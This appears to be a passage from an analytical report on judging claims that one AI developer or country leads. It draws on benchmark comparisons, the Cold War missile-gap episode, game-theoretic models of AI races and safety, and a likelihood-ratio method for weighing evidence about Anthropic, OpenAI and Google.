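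Outsiders could have made a better judgement in January 2025 without inside information. The results on a few mathematics tests, the Arena rating and the narrow meaning of the cost figure were all public within weeks. They couldn't know whether OpenAI had something much better in reserve. OpenAI had already announced o3, which beat R1 by nearly 8 points on the ECI when it was released in April.

### Closed, stable or understated?

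People who think the gap has closed rely mainly on Arena, the Artificial Analysis index and price. According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote after Kimi K3 came out that it had overturned the "conventional wisdom" of a six-to-eight-month lag. That was a fair reading of the rankings in July. But K3 came out 37 days after Fable 5 and a week after GPT-5.6 Sol, when American companies were between model generations. The Artificial Analysis scores have since moved back in America's favour. State of AI, which presents a Chinese lead as a serious possibility, notes that no Chinese model had taken and held first place on Arena's overall ranking.

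This view is stronger as a claim about the number of good developers. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American champions with dozens of capable Chinese companies. CAISI's evaluations fit that picture, as the Chinese model it rated highest came from Moonshot in November 2025, DeepSeek in May 2026 and Z.ai in July. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hold the American lead, but not every American developer is ahead of the Chinese ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored slightly higher on the Artificial Analysis index than Meta's Muse Wonder, at 44.

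The case for a stable gap rests on the ECI and CAISI's tests, which cover more skills and give harder tasks more weight. Both show lags of roughly four to eight months in 2026, close to the average since 2023. Scaling01's trend lines for the two countries never cross. The argument that such a gap matters depends on how fast models improve. If the length of task a model can finish doubles every four months, then when the leader's model can finish a 40-hour task, the model of a developer eight months behind can finish one of about ten hours.

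CAISI's scores give a similar impression. GPT-5.5 was 460 points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so it should solve about 93% of tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time. Customers with easier tasks would hardly notice the difference, which is one reason this view and the first can both seem obvious to the people who hold them.

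Others think all these comparisons understate the gap, because they use released models or ones the developer chose to share. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. One forum comment, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, put the lag on public models at under two months, because Kimi K2.6 narrowly beat the two-month-old Claude Opus 4.6. The commenter then raised the estimate to about six months because Anthropic already had Mythos. Anthropic's published scores support a smaller adjustment, of about two months.

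### Do Chinese developers hide models too?

Adding two months to the lag for American secrecy is right only if Chinese developers release their models as soon as they finish them. The forum commenter assumed that Moonshot released K2.6 within a couple of weeks of finishing it. If Chinese developers also waited two months, the lag between public releases would be about right.

Outsiders have less evidence about Chinese internal models than about American ones. METR's tests of internal models covered only American companies, and no Chinese developer is known to have published scores for its unreleased models, as Anthropic did. Chinese companies have had good reasons to release models quickly, since they are trying to win users from better-known rivals, but this is an inference about their motives.

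Their delays may now grow. On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek posted a policy under which it would approve online access and the release of weights separately, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). DeepSeek would compare each new model with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed models in four areas of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. If the model matched or beat the leading closed models in any area, DeepSeek would keep the weights private unless its own analysis showed a sufficient margin of safety. By the next day the policy was gone from DeepSeek's website, and 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) described it from copies users had saved.

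If DeepSeek follows that policy, it could offer its best model online without releasing the weights, and the open-weight lag would grow while China's lag stayed the same. If DeepSeek did not release a model in either form, Epoch, Arena and CAISI could not evaluate it.

A shortage of chips could also delay releases. EconoTimes reported in late November that American limits on advanced computing might push Z.ai's GLM-5.5, expected that month, into 2027. A delay could mean that Z.ai is still training the model, or that it has finished but has too few chips to serve customers. In the first case the lag would really have grown, while in the second Z.ai would have an unreleased model, as American companies already do.

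## What happens when beliefs about who is ahead are wrong?

Governments and developers that misjudge who is ahead may spend more, race harder or take fewer precautions than the facts justify. The best-documented case is the "missile gap", the mistaken American belief between 1957 and 1961 that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles, which could carry nuclear warheads to the United States.

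### What American analysts believed about Soviet missiles

On 26 August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful ICBM test, and on 4 October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. That December, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs in service sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961, according to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). The table adds the armed services' rival figures, from *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* by the former CIA analysts Bird and Bird, and the agencies' corrected estimate, from the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

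| Date | Who made the estimate | Soviet ICBMs or launchers |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | All agencies | 500 possible by mid-1960 to mid-1961 |
| February 1960 | All agencies | 140 to 200 by mid-1961 |
| 1960 | Air Force | About 200 by mid-1961 |
| 1960 | Army and Navy | About 50 by mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | All agencies except the Air Force | 10 to 25 at that time |
| September 1961 | Air Force, dissenting | About 50 in mid-1961 |

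The Soviets actually had four ICBMs, according to Day's *Of myths and missiles*. The February 1960 estimate was therefore at least 35 times too high, and even the corrected one was too high. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* adds that the first American ICBM entered service in September 1959, four months before the first Soviet one, and that the United States never had fewer ICBMs than the Soviet Union.

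### Why the error lasted four years

American analysts had watched test flights of the first Soviet ICBM closely, so they knew its range and roughly what it could carry, but they knew very little about how many the Soviets were building. They overestimated the number because they assumed that a country with a working missile and a strong motive would build a lot of them. The missile was too cumbersome to deploy widely, and analysts later concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to build only a few and wait for a better design.

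The analysts found no missiles in the field but didn't change their minds, because they could see so little of the Soviet Union. In April 1960 a group drawn from several agencies concluded that the only working ICBM site was the test range, but the official estimate had barely changed by that year's presidential election. To show that the missiles didn't exist, the analysts needed photographs of nearly everywhere the missiles might be. President Eisenhower had stopped flights by the U-2 spy plane for 16 months at the height of the controversy. In August 1960 the first fully successful spy satellite brought back more usable photographs than all 24 U-2 flights, and in 1961 a Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovskiy, told the Americans that very few ICBMs were operational.

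Officials made things worse by how they presented the numbers. Until January 1960, the figures they gave Congress described how many missiles the Soviets could build, and people compared them with how many the United States planned to build. The analysts would have preferred to give no number. Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, wrote in early 1961 that the evidence on production was "fragmentary and equivocal", but that the threat was too serious for them to stay silent.

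The Eisenhower administration had better information but could not rebut the story without revealing how it spied on the Soviet Union, according to the National Park Service's *The Kennedy Administration and the First Minuteman Deployment*.

### What the mistaken belief changed

The supposed gap became an issue in the 1960 election, when John F. Kennedy accused the government of losing the missile race. Roswell Gilpatric, who became Kennedy's deputy defence secretary, told WGBH that the new administration had realised by February or March 1961 that the United States was ahead. Gilpatric announced the American lead in a speech that October. The JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy* reproduces a later conversation, secretly recorded by Kennedy, in which his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, called the gap a myth that "did great harm".

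The harm from a false belief about who is ahead is easy to exaggerate. The United States went from 40 ICBMs in 1961 to more than 1,000 in 1965, but it added most of them after American officials knew they were not behind. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) nevertheless blames this dangerous build-up on the earlier belief that the Soviet Union was ahead. That belief probably mattered most by starting programmes that were then hard to stop. Bird and Bird count about a dozen strategic weapons programmes that received new or faster funding after the Soviet successes of 1957.

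The United States had made a similar mistake in the Second World War, when it built the atomic bomb partly because it feared that Germany would build one first. Albert Einstein, who had urged the government to act, later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail.

### Does knowing more make a race safer?

These cases suggest that developers would be safer if they knew exactly where their rivals stood. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, found that this can be false. In their model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down:

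score = c − s

The team with the highest score wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity and ranges from 0, when a team values a rival's success as much as its own, to 1, when it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Every team picks the safety level that serves it best, given what the others do. Suppose nobody knows even their own capability. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. The cost is an extra risk of ε in the one case in n where it would have won anyway. The gain and the cost balance when s = µ/(en). Armstrong and colleagues work out the other cases in a similar way:

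nobody knows any capability: s = µ / (en)

each team knows only its own: s = c / (en − e + 1)

everyone knows everything: the winner's s = Δ / e

Here Δ is the gap between the two strongest teams, and s is at most 1. The table shows the chance of disaster for two teams. In the first three rows, e is 1 and µ is 2.

| Capabilities | Nobody knows any | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
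| 1.5 and 1.2 | 0% | 25% | 70% |
| 1.9 and 0.4 | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Average over all pairs | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Average when e and µ are both 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

When the teams are close and know it, they cut back on safety. In the first row, the weaker team can score 1.2 by taking no precautions, so the stronger team must keep its score at 1.2, which leaves it only 0.3 of safety. When the gap is large and public, as in the second row, the weaker team cannot win, so the leader can be careful.

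Armstrong and colleagues write in their summary that danger increases the more teams know about each other. Their formulas don't fully support that, since in one case the race is safer when everyone knows everything than when each team knows only its own capability. The race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. They thought AI developers in 2013 were close to this position, because they knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. That is much less true of developers now, who can measure their progress month by month.

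In all three cases the teams may lack information, but none of them believes anything false. The formulas can still show what a missile gap would do. If the teams had capabilities of 1.9 and 0.4 but the leader wrongly thought its rival was at 1.7, it would cut its safety to 0.2. The chance of disaster would rise from 0% to 80%, although the leader was never in danger of losing. The opposite mistake could make the leader lose. If a team at 1.5 wrongly believed its rival was at 0.4, it would choose complete safety and finish with a score of 0.5, which a rival really at 1.2 could beat while still taking some precautions.

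### How much a small lead decides

In that model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues let luck play a part:

chance that team 1 wins = e^(m × k₁) / (e^(m × k₁) + e^(m × k₂))

Here k is a team's capability minus its safety, m is how decisive a lead is, and e is the constant (about 2.718), not enmity. A team that leads by 0.3 wins 65% of the time when m is 2, 86% when m is 6, and nearly always when m is 20.

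A team gains less from cutting corners when the race is less decisive, even if it knows that a rival is close. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, publishing everyone's capabilities is more dangerous than keeping them private only when m, the decisiveness of the race, is above 6. Below that, publication makes the race safer, because the benefit of discovering large gaps outweighs the harm of discovering small ones.

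The consequences therefore depend a lot on how decisive the AI race is. The top spot among released models has recently changed hands about every seven weeks, which suggests that a small lead matters little. It would matter much more if the leading model sped up its developer's research enough for the lead to keep growing.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also apply the model to history. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much a lead was worth, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing their results. By 1942 the Americans could forecast when they would have a bomb. They were working in secret, and in 1944 they spent 0.4% of GDP on the project. The missile gap fits the model less well. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat the United States as believing it was behind and taking risks to catch up. They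 suggest that it might have held back if the Soviets had proved their boasts. That seems doubtful, because Sputnik was public proof of a Soviet lead, and the Americans responded by racing.

### When hidden progress makes restraint harder

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, view openness more favourably. In their model, two firms continuously choose how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), while safety research advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. The firms can show restraint by keeping pace with safety research, and each can punish a rival that speeds up by racing too.

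Secrecy weakens that threat. Suppose firms learn about each other's models only when they are released, after a lag of L. A firm that breaks an understanding to go slowly can run at full speed for that long before its rival notices, which gives it a hidden lead of:

lead = L × (1 − g)

If safety research moves at half the maximum speed and the lag is four months, a firm that cheats gains the equivalent of two months' work at full speed. Fudenberg and Koh work out when that gain is enough to break the understanding. The table applies their formula, with profit and discount figures from one of their examples and a constant disaster rate whenever a firm is ahead of safety research. The units of time are arbitrary, so only the comparison between rows matters.

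| Disaster rate | Longest lag at which restraint can last |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | Any |

Firms' openness matters when the danger is moderate. If the danger is small, they race however open they are, and if it is large, they have reason to hold back even if they can't see each other. In the moderate range, a 50% increase in the disaster rate makes the longest workable lag about seven times as long.

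Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their progress before release, for example through outside evaluators such as METR. Openness can make restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it, because racing by both firms remains a stable outcome at every lag in their model.

The models disagree mainly because information is used differently in each. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their level of safety once and never see how the others respond. They can only use information to judge how close the race is, and a close race is dangerous. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep watching each other, so they can use information to catch cheating. If both models are roughly right, continuous monitoring could be beneficial, but a one-off ranking that shows two developers nearly tied could be harmful.

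The danger also depends on how badly each team wants to win. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends Armstrong and colleagues' model by letting teams pledge to donate part of their profits to good causes if they win. Suppose the teams at 1.5 and 1.2 each pledge half the prize and value donated money as much as their own. That halves their enmity, and the chance of disaster when everyone knows everything falls from 70% to 40%.

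No one has fitted any of these models to data on real developers. They are useful for finding which facts matter, such as how decisive a lead is, but not for estimating how likely a disaster is.

### Who gains from a false impression?

Companies seeking investors benefit from appearing further ahead than they are. For example, GM told investors in 2021 that it expected $50 billion a year from Cruise, though it may have believed this. Meta has less excuse for using a specially tuned version of Llama 4 to claim second place on Arena.

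Companies that want to avoid regulation gain from looking less capable, but the same company can also present itself as ahead. Tesla had almost nothing to report to California for 2019 because its product counted as driver assistance, while Musk argued that a ranking that put Tesla last should be reversed. An outsider would have got very different impressions from the filing and from Musk, though this wasn't deception, because Tesla had classified its product correctly.

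In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. This comes closer to understatement, because its private estimate was just under two. Nothing shows that Anthropic chose the wording to avoid scrutiny.

Officials who want bigger budgets gain when an enemy looks strong. In the 1950s the Air Force, which would operate most of the new American missiles, gave the highest estimates of Soviet ones. Bird and Bird point out that these estimates affected each service's share of the defence budget, but the Arms Control Association says it is hard to be sure of the Air Force's motives. It also notes that governments often get technical assessments of foreign weapons from firms that could win the contracts to counter them. AI has the same problem, since the developers hold much of the best evidence about how fast the technology is moving.

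Opposition politicians also gain from overestimates of a rival's strength. Kennedy relied on the Air Force's figures even though Eisenhower's officials had given him lower ones. A rival may also exaggerate its own strength. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and told his son that the number of missiles mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power. His bluff helped cause the American build-up that left the Soviet Union far behind.

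Other countries hide their capabilities. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990, and Emery-Xu and colleagues credit the secrecy with preventing an arms race with its rivals.

### Do safety warnings also advertise a lead?

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said the model had found serious flaws in widely used software, and it began helping defenders fix them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the presentation "fear-based marketing". *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) examines whether an honest warning can act as an advertisement.

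In Ding's model, a laboratory that finds solid evidence that its AI has a dangerous capability can publish a warning or stay silent. A warning lets defenders protect themselves. A rival also learns from it that the danger is real, which is a reason to be careful, and that the laboratory may be well advanced, which is a reason to hurry. The rival speeds up only if it thinks the laboratory is likely enough to be advanced. Advanced laboratories have more to lose from a faster rival, so they stay silent more often.

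Suppose that 60% of laboratories with such evidence are advanced, and that a rival speeds up only if it thinks a laboratory that publishes a warning is at least 50% likely to be advanced. If every laboratory had to publish, rivals would always speed up. But publishing is voluntary, so some advanced laboratories keep quiet, and only half of the warnings come from advanced ones. With plausible values for the other parameters, the rival speeds up after about one warning in five.

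Rewarding laboratories for publishing warnings can make rivals speed up more often. If the reward doubles the benefit of publishing, laboratories in this example warn twice as often and rivals are twice as likely to respond to each warning, so rivals speed up four times as often. An outsider who looked only at the published warnings would see no sign of a problem, because half of them would still come from advanced laboratories. Ding finds that a private channel for some warnings can make rivals less likely to react to each public one.

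The evidence that this happens is thin. Ding acknowledges that public records can't show whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's plans. Anthropic also published the model's benchmark results alongside the warning, so rivals didn't have to infer its strength. The better example is about progress rather than danger. OpenAI reported that it started working on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours that somebody else had made a breakthrough.

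Altman's remark is partly right, since people do learn from a warning like Anthropic's that the company has a strong model. But the warning can still be true. Defenders who receive details of a software flaw can check that it exists, so this kind of claim is much harder to fake than a claim to be ahead.

### Policies defended by a claim about who leads

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China, with a quarter of the proceeds going to the US government. He defended the decision by pointing out that American customers were already moving to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the deal excluded. This implied that the United States would keep its lead. Anyone could check that the H200 was an older chip, but the effect of the sales on the lead depends on how much a chip shortage was holding Chinese developers back, which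 Trump did not estimate.

Three days later he signed an executive order against state laws on AI that his administration considered too strict. He wrote that the country was in a race with its adversaries for supremacy and that American companies needed freedom from cumbersome regulation to win. As evidence that his approach worked, he cited trillions of dollars of investment. He gave no measure of how close the adversaries were or how much the state laws slowed American companies. On Epoch AI's index, Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average.

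In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of other American AI companies soon supported him. The usual objection, as Fudenberg and Koh describe it, is that if one company slows down, a rival will press ahead. The strength of that objection depends on the size of the lead. If Chinese developers are six months behind, American companies could together stop for nearly six months before losing first place, provided the Chinese companies didn't speed up. An American company only a week ahead of another could not stop alone for more than a week without losing its lead.

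## How should a claim that one developer is ahead be checked?

An investor or official who hears that one AI developer is ahead can use public information to check much of the claim in an afternoon. The check shows what the claim means, how good the evidence for it is and how soon it will go out of date, though it may not settle who leads.

### What carries over from self-driving cars

The most useful lesson from self-driving is to rely on signals that a weak company would struggle to produce, such as millions of driverless miles. The closest equivalents in AI are proofs of famous conjectures and good results on private tests that somebody else runs.

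Outsiders can also expect to identify the leading group more easily than they can rank its members, as Navigant did with Waymo and GM in 2019.

Outsiders can try every released AI model, which they couldn't do with self-driving prototypes, but only a few evaluators, such as METR, can try unreleased models.

Leads in AI are much shorter than Waymo's lead in driverless operation. Waymo has been ahead in the United States since at least January 2018, so a year-old ranking would still have the right company at the top. On Epoch AI's index, a new model took the top place eight times between April 2025 and April 2026.

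An AI model can be best at one job and second at another. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra initially scored 166 on Epoch's index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 in software engineering. A mathematician and a software company could therefore have correctly named different leaders.

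### Two races with different horses

In *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, an opinion piece published in Fortune on 4 December 2026, soon after Anthropic listed its shares, the finance writer Igor Pejic argues that the listing left "a de facto two-horse race between Anthropic and Google". He thinks that cash often translates directly into better models. Anthropic raised $107 billion, including a private placement, and can now raise more from the public. Google has its own chips, data centres and products. OpenAI loses far more money than Anthropic, so Pejic expects it could list only at a disappointing price.

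Eight days earlier, Michael Parekh had also called frontier AI a two-horse race in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (2026), but he named Anthropic and OpenAI as the two leaders. He reported the same score for their best public models, about 174 on Epoch's index, and judged the companies "neck and neck".

An older version of the claim already looks wrong. In July the research firm SemiAnalysis described OpenAI and Anthropic as a duopoly and put Google fifth, according to 台灣產經新聞網's *OpenAI與Anthropic形成雙強格局 Google算力策略失誤跌落第五* (2026). It faulted Google for leasing up to a million of its chips to Anthropic with no right to take them back. Three months later Google had the top model on the Artificial Analysis index.

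### Which sense of "ahead", on what date, against whom?

Pejic is predicting who will win later, while Parekh's scoreboard mostly compares models and revenue today. Both could be right if OpenAI is level now and falls behind next year. Anyone who read the Fortune headline as news that OpenAI's current models had fallen behind misread it.

A forecast also needs an end date, and Pejic writes only of "years to come". One checkable version is that at the end of 2027, Anthropic and Google will have the two highest-scoring released models on Epoch's index, counting one model per developer. This version leaves out the business side of Pejic's argument, but people could agree on whether the forecast came true.

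The date also matters for claims about the present. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first on 28 October (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). By 18 November, the newer Gemini 4 Neon was third, behind GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). Neon was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, so Google's place could easily change again before the end of the year.

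The ranking of models that are already out can change. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro was narrowly ahead of Claude Fable 5 in Epoch AI's June scores, but Fable 5 leads by 0.77 points in a later Epoch table that runs into August. It is also unclear whether Fable 5 counted as released in June. 商傳媒 reported that Anthropic announced it on 9 June, had to withdraw it three days later because of American export controls, and didn't bring it back until 1 July. The strongest model that customers could use in late June may therefore have been OpenAI's, even if Anthropic's was better.

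Finally, someone has to decide which companies to compare. Pejic leaves out Meta and SpaceX because their models "lack clout in the market". That is reasonable when comparing businesses, and the leading Chinese companies are also small by that standard. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI. Leaving companies out is riskier when comparing models. On a test of office work in October, Artificial Analysis scored Google's Carbon below models from SpaceX, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot, even though Carbon was first overall. A forecast for 2027 should leave some room for these companies, since SemiAnalysis ranked Google itself fifth only five months ago.

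### Do the figures cover the same period?

The claim and the scoreboard rely on these figures:

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Do the periods match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly revenue | $17 billion | $10 billion | Yes, both cover July to September 2026 |
| Annualised revenue | $81 billion | "headed to" about $70 billion | No, OpenAI hadn't reached its figure |
| Company value | about $1.2 trillion | $1.25 trillion | No, a share price in late November against an earlier private valuation |
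| Computing commitments | about $895 billion | about $750 billion | Unclear, since each total covers several years |
| Best public model on Epoch's index | about 174 | about 174 | Yes |

Annualised revenue shows how much the mismatch can matter. OpenAI's $10 billion quarter equals $40 billion a year, and that rate applies roughly to the middle of the quarter, in mid-August. According to Pejic, both companies' revenue was growing by about 50% a quarter. If that continued, the rate at a later date would be:

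later rate = mid-August rate × 1.5^(months since mid-August ÷ 3)

OpenAI would have reached about $49 billion by the end of September and about $73 billion by the end of December. Anthropic's rate would have risen from $68 billion in mid-August to about $83 billion at the end of September. The scoreboard may therefore be comparing Anthropic's September figure with a forecast of OpenAI's December figure. It shows Anthropic 16% ahead, but the lead was 70% when both companies were compared over the same three months.

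In the investment newsletter *ANT and GOOG Smash OpenAI*, Sharp (2026) gave a third figure for OpenAI's annualised revenue, $50 billion, and wrote that revenue had stalled there for two months. The $50 billion fits the end of September. The evidence for the stall is weak until somebody finds the original figures, because Sharp credits the chart behind it to ChatGPT, OpenAI's own chatbot.

The comparison of company values went out of date within days. Anthropic and OpenAI had looked roughly equal in value on 26 November, but Anthropic's shares rose from about $82 to more than $110 in the week to 1 December. If $82 corresponds to Parekh's $1.2 trillion, $110 implies about $1.6 trillion, nearly 30% more than OpenAI's last private valuation.

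### Who measured the figures, and who gains from them?

Anthropic's revenue figure comes from its filing for a stock market listing, and a company that misstates its accounts there can face lawsuits. OpenAI is still private, so its figures reached the public through the press. Google, the company claimed to be ahead, has no comparable figure because it sells much of its AI to businesses as part of its Workspace and cloud products.

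Pejic also cites an estimate that Anthropic receives 55% of what businesses spend on access to language models, nearly double OpenAI's share. The estimate comes from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. It may still be accurate, but an outsider should want a second estimate from someone without a stake.

Benchmarks need the same check. Faisal (2026) reported in *Google's Gemini 4 Neon Takes the LiveBench Crown From OpenAI and Anthropic* that Neon scored 87.4% on LiveBench, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models tied at 84.9%. LiveBench is run by Abacus.AI, which had its own model in fifth place on LiveBench's coding table in August, so it has an interest in the rankings but little reason to favour Google. A bigger problem is that the article dates the data to 6 November, but Google launched Neon on 18 November. LiveBench may have tested Neon early or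 updated the table later, and a careful reader would check the table itself before relying on the result.

### What would be visible if the claim were false?

Evidence supports a claim only if it would look different were the claim false. Anthropic's listing would probably have gone much the same even if OpenAI is still one of the two strongest developers at the end of 2027, so it does little to support the claim that OpenAI won't be. Pejic attributes the rise in Anthropic's shares partly to their inclusion in a major stock index, which has nothing to do with OpenAI's models.

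His argument about the listing also works partly in OpenAI's favor. He writes that a wild, lasting rally would have helped OpenAI by showing that investors would accept another, riskier AI company. Anthropic's shares rose by about a third in the week before he published. One week isn't a lasting rally, but by his reasoning it helps OpenAI slightly.

The money will also run down quickly. Anthropic was spending about $40 billion a year on computing power in the third quarter. If that kept growing fourfold a year and revenue paid for none of it, $107 billion would last about a year. Revenue will pay for a lot of it, so the listing gives Anthropic an advantage, but it has to keep attracting customers or investors just as OpenAI does. Meta's record is another reason for doubt. It spent heavily in 2026, but its models still ranked behind the best from Anthropic and OpenAI on the Artificial Analysis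 index.

Strong evidence that OpenAI was falling behind would be several models in a row that missed the top three, cancelled computing commitments, or fundraising at a much lower valuation. In early December the signs were mixed. OpenAI's losses were heavy, but by Pejic's own account its revenue was growing as fast as Anthropic's, and it had a stronger model in reserve. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) also ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on GDPx, a new set of 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design and law. It found the model bad at software engineering, but each field has only about 19 tasks, too few to draw firm conclusions about any one field.

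### Weighing the evidence with numbers

Outsiders can combine evidence like this with likelihood ratios. Start with a prior, which is the probability you would give the claim before seeing the new evidence, and turn it into odds:

odds = probability ÷ (1 − probability)

Then ask how likely you would be to see each signal if the claim were true and if it were false:

likelihood ratio = chance of the signal if the claim is true ÷ chance of the signal if it is false

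new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A ratio of 1 means the signal is not evidence for or against the claim. The further the ratio is from 1 in either direction, the stronger the evidence.

The probabilities below are illustrative, and another reader could reasonably choose different ones. The first claim to check is the one many readers would take from the headline, that Anthropic and Google already have the two strongest released models. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are the only candidates and nothing else is known, each pair is equally likely to be the top two, so the claim has a prior probability of one third, or odds of 0.5.

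OpenAI's operating loss, which was 24 times Anthropic's in the third quarter, is a weak signal. A company may lose a lot of money because its models are falling behind or because it is spending heavily to stay in front. If the chance of such a loss were 60% when the claim is true and 50% when it is false, the likelihood ratio would be 1.2. That would raise the odds from 0.5 to 0.6, and the probability from 33% to 38%.

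The strong evidence is the November result from Artificial Analysis, which ran the same tests on all three companies' models and ranked Google's last. Suppose the chance of that result is 10% if Google's model is really stronger than OpenAI's and 80% if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is then 0.125, which lowers the odds that Google's model is stronger from 0.6 to 0.075, and the probability from about 38% to 7%.

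Pejic's forecast for the end of 2027 needs a slightly lower prior, say 30%, because another company might break into the top two. OpenAI's losses matter more for that forecast, because they could limit what it can build next year. A test result from November matters much less, because leads are so short-lived.

| Step | Anthropic and Google have the two strongest released models now | They will at the end of 2027 |
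|---|---|---|
| Prior | 33% | 30% |
| After OpenAI's losses | 38% (ratio 1.2) | 39% (ratio 1.5) |
| After the November test | 7% (ratio 0.125) | 31% (ratio 0.7) |

The same test result nearly rules out one version of the claim and barely affects the other. The two signals almost cancel out, so the outsider's forecast hardly changes.

### Why one source counts once

Pejic gives several financial reasons to doubt OpenAI: its revenue is smaller, its losses are larger, and investors would probably value it poorly. Counting these as three separate signals, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would overstate the evidence. It would multiply the odds by 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4, and raise the forecast from 30% to 59%.

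But all three come largely from the same quarterly accounts. A loss is revenue minus costs, and investors base a valuation mostly on revenue and losses. Once you know the loss, the other two tell you little that is new. The right calculation uses the ratio for each signal given the ones already counted:

combined ratio = ratio of A × ratio of B given A × ratio of C given A and B

If investors know a little more about OpenAI than the accounts show, a ratio of 1.1 might be reasonable for the valuation and 1 for the smaller revenue. The combined ratio is then 1.5 × 1.1 × 1 = 1.65, which raises the forecast only to 41%.

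Evidence for OpenAI can be double-counted in the same way. The tie at 174 that Parekh reports and Hong's finding that OpenAI and Anthropic had the top two models both come from Epoch's index, so they count as one piece of evidence. GDPx is closer to a second piece, because its developers commissioned new tasks from 14 specialist suppliers. The quickest way to catch repeats is to trace every figure back to whoever measured it.

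### How to state the result

The result should be a range, because the inputs are guesses. For the claim about current models, a prior from 20% to 50% and a ratio for the November test from 1/16 to 1/4 give a final probability between 2% and 23%. For the forecast, similarly large changes to the prior and both ratios give roughly 15% to 50%, so only the claim about current models can be answered firmly.

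Words for confidence should also be tied to numbers. In a 1964 essay, CIA analyst Sherman Kent proposed that analysts attach fixed odds to their words. "Probably not" would mean about 30%, give or take 10 points, and "almost certainly not" about 7%, give or take 5. On that scale, the central estimates are "almost certainly not" for the claim about current models and "probably not" for the forecast.

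A careful outsider could put the result this way:

> As of 4 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI probably have the two strongest released models, with Google close behind. It is unclear which of the first two is ahead. There is a 15% to 50% chance that Anthropic and Google will have the two strongest released models at the end of 2027. This judgement should be checked again by 22 January 2027, or sooner if any of the three releases a new top model.

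The January date is seven weeks after the claim, which is how long a model has typically held first place on Epoch's index recently. The forecast should be reviewed later, when OpenAI publishes audited accounts for its own listing, which Parekh expects in 2027.
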